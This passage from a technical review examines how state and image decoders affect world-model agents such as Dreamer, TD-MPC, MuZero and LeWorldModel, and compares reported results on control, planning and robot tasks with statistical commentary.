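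Suppose a hidden switch is set to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and nothing the agent has seen reveals which. The latent can't store the setting, so the decoder minimises its squared error by predicting 0. The model then represents the average of the two situations rather than both possibilities. In the paper's terms, training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the privileged information. The bound stays loose because the encoder lacks the information needed to make it exact.

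The researchers conclude that Informed Dreamer does not benefit from targets that contain more information about the state than the observation does. They suggest that it may instead benefit from targets that leave out irrelevant parts of the observation. The first conclusion is too strong if "observation" means only the current one. In Repeat Previous, the current symbol does not reveal the earlier ones, yet decoding them produced the largest improvement. The agent had seen those symbols, so it could remember them. The hidden switch is different because past observations do not reveal its setting.

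Reinformed Dreamer adds a second encoder that receives the privileged information during training. The decoder learns from this encoder's latents, and the predictor learns to match them. The ordinary encoder learns to match the predictor and also learns directly from the decoding loss. After training, the agent uses only the ordinary encoder.

In tests on Mountain Hike, Pop Gym and Velocity Control, with five runs per task, Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both DreamerV3 and Informed Dreamer in all but four environments. The tests did not include Flickering Control, where Informed Dreamer had lost on 16 of 18 tasks, so it is unknown whether the second encoder helps with camera images.

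Scaffolder, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses privileged information more extensively. It trains one world model with this information and one without it. The privileged model generates the rollouts used to train the policy. At each step, a decoder turns the privileged model's latent into an observation, and the unprivileged model encodes that observation into the kind of latent the finished agent will have.

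According to Lambrechts and colleagues, Scaffolder outperformed Informed Dreamer in earlier work. In their comparison, Reinformed Dreamer matched or outperformed Scaffolder in most environments but did worse in two Velocity Control and two Mountain Hike environments. Scaffolder's results provide little evidence about the effect of state decoders alone, because the privileged information is also an input to the model that generates the training rollouts.

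The methods also differ in training time. Informed Dreamer took almost exactly as long to train as DreamerV3. Reinformed Dreamer took 18 to 22% longer, and Scaffolder took 82 to 117% longer. If training time is limited, a comparison at equal numbers of steps will make Scaffolder look better than it is.

### Adding reconstruction to TD-MPC

TD-MPC has no decoder. *Model Predictive Control with Self-supervised Representation Learning* (Matthies, Hafez and colleagues, 2023) adds one that reconstructs the observation. The decoder's gradients pass back through the rollout and train the encoder and the predictor.

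Three of their tests used physical measurements as the observation, so the decoder was in effect a coupled state decoder. With the decoder, the agent learned faster and reached higher returns on Finger Turn Hard and Cheetah Run. On Acrobot Swingup, it improved faster at first but ended with a lower return. These results are the closest evidence on what a coupled state decoder would do in TD-MPC2. However, the encoder received the same measurements that the decoder had to reproduce, so the decoder could help the latent preserve them but could not add information.

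The comparison may favour the decoder for two reasons. Matthies and colleagues chose a separate reconstruction weight for each task (2.0 for Finger Turn Hard, 0.25 for Cheetah Run and 0.275 for Acrobot Swingup). They also took the baseline results from TD-MPC's public code repository instead of running the baseline alongside their own version.

With camera images, they ran both versions themselves. These are the returns after 500,000 steps:

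| Task | TD-MPC | With picture decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 561 ± 35 | 435 ± 79 |
| Reacher Easy | 668 ± 217 | 768 ± 178 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 442 ± 187 | 392 ± 132 |

The return on Cheetah Run fell by 22%. With five runs per version, a t-test on the reported figures, allowing for unequal variances, gives *p* ≈ 0.02. This suggests a significant drop, although Matthies and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly on any task. The differences on the other two tasks are well within the variation between runs.

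On Cheetah Run, a decoder raised the return when it reconstructed measurements but lowered it when it reconstructed pictures, so results for picture decoders may not carry over to state decoders.

### Reconstruction and consistency in MuZero

MuZero plays board and video games by searching through sequences of actions in its latent space. It trains its latent only to predict rewards, values and its own policy. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, added either a reconstruction loss or a consistency loss. The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to produce the next five observations from predicted latents. The consistency loss makes each predicted latent resemble the one that the encoder computes from the real observation.

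Each agent had about 100,000 steps of experience, or roughly two hours of play. The table shows mean scores with 95% confidence intervals, from ten runs on Pong and five on each of the other games:

| Game | MuZero | With reconstruction | With consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 8.4 (3.3 to 13.3) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) |
| Breakout | 66 (43 to 101) | 45 (35 to 54) | 88 (71 to 105) |
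| Ms. Pac-Man | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 644 (549 to 741) | 649 (547 to 766) |

Reconstruction did not clearly help in any game. In Ms. Pac-Man, reconstruction and the consistency loss each lowered the score by 30%, so the harm there cannot be specific to reconstructing pixels. Popovici suggests that both losses work less well in visually complex games when data is scarce, but three games are too few to establish this.

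Breakout gives clearer evidence that the reconstruction weight affects the score. When Popovici raised the weight from 2 to 16, the mean score fell from 45 to 21, and all five runs at the higher weight scored below the worst run without a decoder. In Pong, the mean score varied irregularly as the weight increased from 0.5 to 16. The confidence intervals were about 7 to 20 points wide, so much of that variation could be chance.

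A decoder's effect depends on what else trains the latent, so these results need not contradict DreamerV3's dependence on reconstruction. DreamerV3 was designed around reconstruction, and stopping the reconstruction gradients removes the latent's main source of detail about the observation. MuZero and TD-MPC already learn useful latents from reward and value losses, so a decoder has less to add and may compete with those losses. Dreamer can also work without reconstructing images if another loss replaces reconstruction. MuDreamer, a 2024 variant by Maxime Burchi and Radu Timofte, learns to predict values and past actions instead of reconstructing its input.

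### Improving a robot policy inside a latent model

In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a picture decoder helped in a world model based on LeWorldModel. They freeze a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and train a small second policy to correct its actions. The second policy learns mostly from rollouts in the latent world model, with a reward of 1 when a learned detector judges that the task is complete.

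On LIBERO Long, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the corrections raised the success rate from 52.0% to 71.2%. The policy improved less when Tang and colleagues removed the image decoder from the world model's training. They argue that the decoder helps the latent keep information that the second policy and its critic need. Maes and colleagues found the opposite for planning with LeWorldModel, and Tang and colleagues suggest that planning may work better with a more compact latent. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by comparing planning and policy learning on the same latents and tasks.

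In another version, Tang and colleagues fed the decoded pictures back to the frozen robot policy during rollouts so that it could propose new actions, but the success rate was lower than when it reused its original proposal. A decoder can therefore improve the latent through its gradients even if its output is too inaccurate to act on.

The model also has a state decoder that predicts the robot's proprioception from each predicted latent. During rollouts, the second policy and its critic receive these predictions as inputs. Tang and colleagues did not test the model without this decoder, so its contribution to the 71.2% is unknown. Removing the decoder would also remove an input to the policy and critic, so any drop in success would be hard to attribute to the absence of the decoding loss.

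### Do the usual explanations hold?

Results on individual tasks give little support to the common argument that reconstruction helps when rewards are rare by giving the encoder something else to learn from. With velocity input, Informed Dreamer's mean return on the sparse-reward version of cart-pole swing-up rose from 37 to 102, but the standard deviation over its five runs was 140. With flickering images, the return on the same task fell from 347 to 285. Yarats and colleagues' state decoder hurt performance on ball-in-cup catch, where the only reward comes from catching the ball.

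Sparse rewards also can't explain the benefit Tang and colleagues found. They train and freeze the world model before the second policy learns from any reward, so the decoder must help by changing what the latent contains. Repeat Previous suggests a narrower argument, that a decoder helps when it trains the agent to remember something that would take too long to learn from reward alone.

An image-reconstruction loss is poorly suited to preserving small details that matter for the task, though this is another argument made for reconstruction. A ball covering 4 pixels of a 96-by-96-pixel screen makes up about 0.04% of the image, so leaving it out barely changes the average error. Popovici's decoder for Pong first learned the score and boundary lines, and the ball and paddles still had visible flaws at the end of training.

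A state decoder can give the ball's position as much weight as any other quantity. In flickering Pong, Informed Dreamer raised the score from −3.5 to −0.9, consistent with this advantage. In flickering Breakout, where the ball matters just as much, the score rose only from 2.1 to 2.6, well within the variation between runs.

The best-controlled evidence shows that decoding a useless quantity can slow learning. In one version of Mountain Hike, Lambrechts and colleagues trained the decoder to predict the agent's usual noisy position and a random orientation unrelated to the true one. The agent learned more slowly than ordinary DreamerV3. As they made both labels more accurate, the agent learned faster, and with accurate labels it overtook DreamerV3. Only the decoder's targets changed, so the difference in learning speed can be attributed to them. This result fits the earlier two-quantity example,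 in which a decoding loss displaced what the task needed.

Irrelevant visual detail is not always so harmful. Yarats and colleagues added coloured balls bouncing in the background of several control tasks. Their agent, which reconstructs only the current frames, performed well, while PlaNet and another agent that predicts future latents did much worse. All three agents reconstruct images, so the difference may come from having to predict the balls' motion. However, the agents also differ in other ways, and the experiment does not isolate this cause.

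### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares detached and coupled state decoders on the same Dreamer or TD-MPC2 agent. The DreamerV3 ablation comes close to this comparison for image decoders, because one of its versions has a detached decoder.

A direct test for state decoders would keep DreamerV3's picture decoder in every version and change only whether the state decoder's gradients reach the latent. Flickering Control would be a good place to run it. If the version with these gradients did as well there as the version without them, the missing picture decoder would explain Informed Dreamer's lower returns. If it did worse, the state decoder would be the cause. TD-MPC2 has no picture decoder, so the same test would only require adding or removing the stop-gradient.

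Such a test should also include versions trained on one fixed set of recordings, because the source of the data can reverse a comparison. Yarats and colleagues saved the experience of an agent trained on images and used it to train two new agents, one from images and one from the true state. The image-based agent did better, although state-based agents usually do better when agents collect their own data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that the saved experience suited the image-based agent.

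## Effect on planning towards a goal

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel learn from recordings without rewards. A Dreamer agent's policy and critic can adapt to whatever latent they receive, but these two models have neither. Their planner ranks plans only by the squared latent distance to the goal picture:

cost = ‖*ẑ*_H − *z*_goal‖²

A coupled decoder changes how the model computes one or both of these latents, so it changes the cost that the planner minimises.

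In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) show how this ranking can go wrong. They took failed LeWorldModel trials on OGBench-Cube, restored the simulator to the moment of planning, and ran other plans that the search had considered. In one trial, the original plan left the cube 10 centimetres from its goal, while another plan brought it within 1.5 centimetres. Yet when they encoded images of the two actual outcomes, the encoder placed the failure closer to the goal in latent space, with a cost of 207 compared with 345 for the success.

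In a second trial, the encoded outcomes were in the right order, with a cost of 227 for the failure and 81 for the success. The error came from the predictor, which gave the failure a cost of 2.9 and the success a cost of 55. Zeng and colleagues picked both cases from failed trials, so the cases show that such reversals happen but not how often.

### Why accurate readout does not fix the distance

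A quantity can be perfectly readable and still have little influence on the cost. Suppose LeWorldModel's regularizer works perfectly, so the latent has a variance of 1 in every direction, and a linear decoder reads a standardised quantity without error as *s* = *w*·*z*. Since *s* also has a variance of 1, the vector *w* must have length 1. If a plan misses the goal value by Δ*s*, the cost is then at least

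‖Δ*z*‖² ≥ (*w*·Δ*z*)² = Δ*s*²

Perfect readout guarantees only this minimum. In Hara and Suzuki's cube-stacking task, the hand's position has a standard deviation of about 5.8 centimetres along each axis, if positions are normally distributed. Missing the goal by the full tolerance of 2 centimetres must then add at least (2/5.8)², or 0.12, to the cost. By comparison, the cost between two unrelated latents is about 384. An error of 0.025 in each of the other 189 directions would also add 0.12, so if such errors vary from plan to plan, they can outweigh a 2-centimetre miss.

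A coupled decoder may do better than this minimum, for example by making the encoder store the hand's position along more directions. But, as Hara and Suzuki point out, the decoding loss has no term for distances between latents.

With a frozen encoder, the decoder has even less scope, because the latent of the goal picture stays the same.

### Image decoders

When Zhou and colleagues used the picture decoder's loss to help train DINO-WM's predictor, the success rate on PushT fell from 92% to 80%. They take this as a reason to keep reconstruction separate from the features used for planning. The loss probably pulled the predictions away from the features that the encoder computes for real frames, which would distort the distance to the goal. It could not have filled the latent with irrelevant visual detail, because the encoder was frozen.

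Maes and colleagues ran a similar test on LeWorldModel, where the reconstruction loss can also change the encoder. With this loss, success on PushT fell from 96.0% (± 2.8) to 86.0% (± 7.5). They suggest that reconstruction makes the latent encode details that don't matter for control. If these spreads come from three training runs, as in their main PushT result, a t-test gives *p* ≈ 0.14. The result is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the drop is similar in size to DINO-WM's.

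Both tests used only PushT. Tang and colleagues' robot policy learned inside a LeWorldModel instead of searching for plans, and it improved more with a picture decoder.

### Decoding the quantities that decide success

Hara and Suzuki trained their linear decoders to predict the quantities that determine whether a trial succeeds, using both encoder and predictor outputs. They discarded the decoders after training, so the planner used the same inputs and cost formula as before.

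Each trial starts from a recorded state, and its goal is the state that the recording reached 25 steps later. The agent has 50 steps to reach it. The tasks are stacking, OGBench-Cube, PushT and one in which a robot puts a pod into a coffee machine. The coffee task uses the same tolerances as stacking. The score in OGBench-Cube depends only on the cube's position, while in PushT it depends on the agent and the block together.

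The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, with significant changes in bold. The first four rows use LeWorldModel, and the others use frozen encoders:

| Task | Success without decoder | Hand or agent only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 30.1% | −1.30 | −0.40 | **+5.05** |
| Coffee | 34.0% | 0.00 | **+3.90** | −0.60 |
| OGBench-Cube | 68.5% | +0.25 | **+3.40** | **+3.25** |
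| PushT | 91.5% | **+2.00** | +0.20 | **+3.50** |
| Stacking, small DINOv2 | 32.0% | **+7.10** | **−7.70** | **+4.20** |
| Stacking, large DINOv2 | 34.7% | **+3.60** | not tested | not tested |
| Stacking, V-JEPA 2 | 29.5% | **−5.10** | not tested | not tested |

On each of the four LeWorldModel tasks, at least one decoder raised the success rate by 3 to 5 points. But picking the best decoder after seeing the results makes this gain look more reliable than it is. Hara and Suzuki recommend decoding every quantity in the success criterion, which gave a significant gain on three of the four tasks and none on the coffee task.

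Decoding every quantity could still reduce success, although the paper also stresses that it never did so significantly. On coffee trials in which the pod had to move, success fell by 2.8 points when both quantities were decoded, close to the significant drop of 3.7 points when only the hand was decoded. The paired tests also don't account for variation between training runs, which was large in stacking.

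Decoding quantities outside the success criterion made no significant difference. On OGBench-Cube, decoding the hand changed success by 0.25 points, and on Reacher, decoding the fingertip instead of the joint angles lowered it by 1.25 points.

The models with a frozen DINOv2 encoder already receive the hand's position as an input, yet decoding it still improved success. Because the encoder could not change, the gain must have come from the predictor or from the small embedding through which the hand's position enters the latent.

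### Gains on some trials and losses on others

The earlier split of the stacking trials, by whether a cube had to move, also applies to the other decoders and to coffee. These are the changes in percentage points, again with significant changes in bold:

| Task and decoder | Only the hand must move | An object must move too |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking, no decoder | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| Hand only | **+5.9** | **−8.2** |
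| Objects only | **−7.9** | **+6.8** |
| Both | **+9.1** | +1.2 |
| Coffee, no decoder | 41.7% | 19.9% |
| Hand only | +2.0 | **−3.7** |
| Object only | **+5.3** | +1.4 |
| Both | +0.6 | −2.8 |

In stacking, each partial decoder helped the trials that depended on its target and harmed the others. The final positions show the same trade-off. In the moving-cube trials that both models failed, the hand-only decoder reduced the hand's final distance from its goal from 5.1 to 3.2 centimetres, but increased the cubes' distance from 9.8 to 11.1 centimetres.

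The pattern did not hold everywhere. On coffee, decoding the object helped even when only the hand had to move. On PushT, neither partial decoder significantly worsened performance in either group of trials.

A higher weight on the hand made the trade-off worse. At weights of 0.03, 0.1 and 1, success on hand-only trials rose by 14.8, 14.5 and 5.9 points, while success on the other trials fell by 3.9, 7.0 and 8.2 points. Overall success rose by 5.25 points at the lowest weight but fell by 1.3 at the highest, so testing only a weight of 1 would have missed the benefit of decoding the hand.

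Decoding the block had little effect on PushT because the scoring rule adds the squared errors of the agent and the block before comparing the total with the tolerance. In a typical trial, the agent contributes 86% of that total, so a more accurately placed block rarely turns a failure into a success.

A finer position could help when the hand stops just short of the goal. This happened in 57% of failed stacking trials in which only the hand had to move, compared with 12% of such failures on coffee. In the remaining failures, the hand either never came close or moved away again after replanning.

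Prediction errors also limited the gains on the coffee task. Without the hand decoder, the model predicted that the chosen plans would leave the hand 2.9 centimetres from the goal, but the hand ended 6.3 centimetres away. With the decoder, the predicted distance was 2.1 centimetres and the actual distance was 4.9, so the gap between prediction and outcome shrank only from 3.4 to 2.8 centimetres.

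### Better readout with lower success

On stacking with the frozen V-JEPA 2 model, a coupled hand decoder reduced the median readout error on predicted latents from 1.18 to 0.58 centimetres. However, the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4% on the same 1,000 trials (*p* = 0.0009).

The median error was already within the 2-centimetre tolerance, so greater precision could help less. That may explain why success did not rise, but not why it fell. Hara and Suzuki tried two changes to the planner's distance formula. One divided each latent number by its standard deviation, so that a few highly variable numbers could not dominate. The other measured distance along the directions the decoder used to read the hand's position. Neither restored success to its original level.

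The encoder was frozen, so the decoder may have made the predictor less accurate at predicting something else, such as the cubes. Training new probes for the cubes on predicted latents, with and without the coupled decoder, would test this.

LeWorldModel gives a similar example. Decoding only the cubes in stacking also made the hand easier to read from the final predicted latent. The median error for the hand fell from 1.47 to 1.13 centimetres, and the share of errors above 2 centimetres fell from 26% to 15%. Yet success fell by 7.9 points on trials in which only the hand had to move. On trials that both models failed, the hand ended 5.1 centimetres from its goal with the decoder and 4.4 without it, while the cubes moved even less with the decoder. The cubes may have gained more influence on the distance, leading the planner to avoid disturbing them at the expense of moving the hand, but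 Hara and Suzuki did not identify the cause.

They also tested the planner's ranking directly. For each trial, they mixed the recorded actions that had reached the goal with 63 noisy copies, then checked how often the recorded actions ranked among the best five:

| Stacking model | Recorded actions in the best five | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| No decoder | 50% | none |
| Hand only, weight 0.03 | 68% | +5.25 |
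| Hand and cubes | 83% | +5.05 |
| Hand only, weight 1 | 85% | −1.30 |

Random ranking would score 8% on this test. The version that ranked plans best had the lowest success rate. The test compares plans close to a known solution, while the planner starts from random actions and must also rank plans that go badly wrong. A model can therefore rank plans near the solution well and still steer the search towards ones that go badly wrong.

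### Decoding bounding boxes

The largest improvement came from Zhu and colleagues' ball game, in which LeWorldModel's latent had omitted the red ball that the agent controls. With a coupled decoder trained on the balls' bounding boxes, a linear probe's squared error for the red ball fell from 0.98 to 0.006 in the version with one white ball. These are the success rates, with LeWorldModel's in brackets:

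| White balls | 4-step plan | 6-step plan | 8-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% (1.1%) | 78.7% (0.2%) | 62.1% (0.0%) |
| 3 | 81.2% (2.7%) | 59.4% (0.8%) | 29.4% (0.0%) |
| 6 | 67.2% (1.9%) | 43.7% (0.1%) | 13.0% (0.4%) |

In this test the agent carries out the whole plan without observing again, so a longer plan leaves more time for prediction errors to accumulate. The goal is exactly 4, 6 or 8 steps away, and the ball must finish within 1 pixel of it. The decoder restored the missing position but did not make long predictions reliable.

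The gains were much smaller on tasks where LeWorldModel already worked. Success rose from 91.2% to 95.2% on PushT, from 84.0% to 86.0% on Two-Room, from 84.8% to 89.6% on Reacher and from 66.4% to 70.0% on OGBench-Cube. With 250 trials per task, each gain is between 5 and 12 extra successes. Individually, these gains are too small to be convincing, but those on PushT and OGBench-Cube are close to the gains that Hara and Suzuki measured with different targets on 2,000 trials.

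Zhu and colleagues also tried removing the decoder's loss from predicted latents and keeping it only on encoded ones:

| Placement of the decoding loss | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Three white balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor outputs | 95.2% | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Encoder outputs only | 94.4% | 69.6% | 73.6% |

The difference is two trials on the first task and one on the second. In the ball game, where each model attempted 1,000 trials, applying the loss to predicted latents added 7.6 points. Most of the benefit still came from the encoder, as expected, since the encoder had omitted the ball.

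More detailed targets did not consistently help. In the three-ball game, bounding boxes gave 81.2% success, the simulator's exact state 77.2%, and a general format that included velocities and angles 55.0%. Trying to decode velocities, which a single frame doesn't show, may have interfered with decoding the positions. On OGBench-Cube, a three-dimensional version of the general format did best, with 74.8%. The labels need not be perfect, since boxes with small random errors in their edges still gave 75.9% in the ball game.

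### Decoding the full state alongside other losses

Zeng and colleagues' method, PhyLatent, adds five losses to LeWorldModel. A small nonlinear state decoder reads encoded and predicted latents. The other losses make the latent less sensitive to brightness and colour, align predicted latents with encoded ones, keep the predicted results of different actions apart, and train a network to remove noise from future latents. They also tested the state decoder alone:

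| Model | OGBench-Cube | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 69.7% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| With state decoder only | 80.7% | 96.3% | 67.2% | 82.8% |
| With all five losses | 81.7% | 96.8% | 82.2% | 85.5% |

The state decoder alone appears to improve performance by 11 and 13 points on two tasks and reduce it by 15 points on another. However, Zeng and colleagues used a released copy of LeWorldModel as the baseline and trained the other models themselves, one copy per task. Their 600 trials per model measure variation between trials, not between training runs.

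The baseline may account for much of the gain in Two-Room. PhyLatent reached 97.5% there without its state decoder, and every version with a loss removed scored at least 95.5%. Cheung and He's experiment is consistent with this, since extra training there gave similar planning success with and without a coupled decoder.

On OGBench-Cube, removing only the state decoder from the full method lowered the success rate from 81.7% to 77.0%. The same group trained both models, so this 4.7-point difference is a better estimate of the decoder's effect than the 11-point gain over the released model. It is close to the 3 to 4 points in the other two studies.

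The Reacher results are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the five losses gave success rates between 33.5% and 79.8%, a range so wide that variation between training runs could explain much of it. The targets may also have lowered success, since they included joint velocities and probably the same unwrapped joint angles that Hara and Suzuki used. But Hara and Suzuki's decoder for those angles reduced success by only 1.7 points, which was not significant.

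Zeng and colleagues also tested whether latent distances reflect physical ones. For each frame, they picked one physically similar frame and one very different frame, then checked which was closer to the original in latent space. On OGBench-Cube, the very different frame was at least as close as the similar one in 45.5% of comparisons with LeWorldModel, which is barely better than chance. With PhyLatent, this fell to 32.8%.

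This measure comes closer to the planner's cost than a probe does, but it did not predict success either. On Reacher, the share of wrong comparisons fell from 47.6% to 33.5% while success stayed the same. On OGBench-Cube, removing the alignment loss reduced the share further, to 28.9%, but also lowered success by 2 points. The physical distance includes quantities such as the hand's angle and the gripper, which don't affect whether the cube reaches its goal.

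### Decoding changes instead of states

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, trained decoders for the robot's own measurements, without object labels. Their model, PSG-JEPA, adds two of these decoders, called heads, to LeWorldModel. The state head reads joint angles, gripper state and hand pose from one latent. The transition head takes two latents from the same recording, one to three model steps apart, and outputs the change in each joint angle between them. This change is the same whichever sequence of actions connects the two poses.

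Both heads use only encoder outputs, and Yan and colleagues discard the heads after training. They then freeze the encoder and train a small network on demonstrations to output an action from the current and goal latents. This network does not search for plans, and it uses neither the world model's predictor nor the distance between latents, so its results cannot show whether the decoders improve the usual planning objective.

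On OGBench-Cube, this network reached 95.0% success with PSG-JEPA's latents after 5 passes through the training data, compared with 80.7% with LeWorldModel's. After 100 passes, it reached 89.7% with LeWorldModel's latents, so the early difference was largely in how quickly the network learned. With 100 passes through only 5% of the demonstrations, it reached 84.5% with PSG-JEPA's latents, and it needed about five times as much data to reach that rate with LeWorldModel's.

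They also used the encoders as the starting point for robot policies. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, average success was 85.3% with PSG-JEPA and 77.7% with LeWorldModel. On a real two-armed robot, each model attempted three tasks 50 times:

| Task | LeWorldModel | PSG-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Place-to-Bread | 62% | 84% |
| Place-to-Plate | 58% | 74% |
| Pour-Water | 60% | 80% |

Over all 150 trials, success rose from 60.0% to 79.3%, more than chance variation between trials would explain. This is rare evidence of a benefit outside simulation. Policy training also updated the encoder, so the result shows that the decoders gave a better starting point but doesn't show that the finished policies used more readable latents.

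Yan and colleagues also trained versions with only one head. The probe columns give average correlations for linear probes, and the planning column gives success on OGBench-Cube after 5 passes:

| Version | State probes | Probes for velocities and actions | Planning | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| State head only | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% | 80.3% |
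| Transition head only | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Both heads | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% | 85.3% |

The state head made the robot's state much easier to decode from the latent but left planning almost unchanged. The transition head raised planning success by more than 12 points, with little change in the state probe results. Even probes for velocities and actions did better with the state head alone than with the transition head alone, so neither these probes nor the state probes would have shown which latent was better for planning.

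One explanation is that the transition head's task is similar to the planner's, since both involve working out what connects two latents. But Yan and colleagues trained another version to predict the action between neighbouring latents, which is even closer to the planner's task. After 10 passes, that version reached 87.3%, compared with 83.3% for LeWorldModel, so similarity to the planner's task cannot be the whole explanation.

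The planning results are averages over three training runs of the planner, so they don't measure variation between world models. On LIBERO-Goal, the difference between the two single-head versions is within the variation between runs.

### When readability and success rise together

Readability and success rose together most clearly when the latent lacked a quantity the planner could not work without, as in the ball game. A probe is a good guide here because a quantity that no probe can recover cannot affect the distance either.

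Once the latent contains every quantity that decides success, a lower readout error is much less informative. The error of Zhu and colleagues' probes, averaged over the whole physical state, changed little on Reacher and OGBench-Cube. On OGBench-Cube, however, the squared error for the cube's position, the only quantity that decides success there, fell from 0.0114 to 0.0072. Quantities such as yaw, which remained unreadable, dominated the average. On Reacher, the error for the joint angles stayed at 0.45 although success rose by 4.8 points. If the joint-angle labels also counted full turns, the probe could have missed a real improvement.

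PhyLatent's probe results show why it matters which quantity is decoded. On OGBench-Cube, the squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.010 for the hand's pose, but only from 0.197 to 0.188 for the cube's pose. More accurate decoding of the hand's pose probably doesn't explain the higher success rate, because the task doesn't score the hand, and decoding the hand alone gave Hara and Suzuki almost no gain on the same task.

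Planning success can also rise without state labels. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) introduces RC-aux, which trains LeWorldModel's latent to reflect whether the agent can reach one state from another within a limited number of actions. The encoder may map two positions on opposite sides of a wall to nearly the same latent, even though the agent needs a long detour to get from one to the other. According to Hara and Suzuki, this training did not change how well physical quantities could be read from the latent.

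*Progress-JEPA* (2026) trains the latent with information about time instead of physical state. On OGBench-Cube, its success rate was 14.2 points higher than LeWorldModel's with the same distance-based planning, and slightly higher than RC-aux's. That gain is several times the 3 to 5 points that state decoders added in the better-controlled comparisons on this task, although the experiments used different trials and training runs.

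A coupled state decoder is most likely to help planning when the planner fails because a quantity that the task scores is missing from the latent or stored too coarsely. Readability and success are likely to diverge when the planner needs something else, such as reliable predictions or information about which states the agent can reach. They can also diverge when the decoder improves how the latent represents one quantity and the planner then gives too little weight to another.
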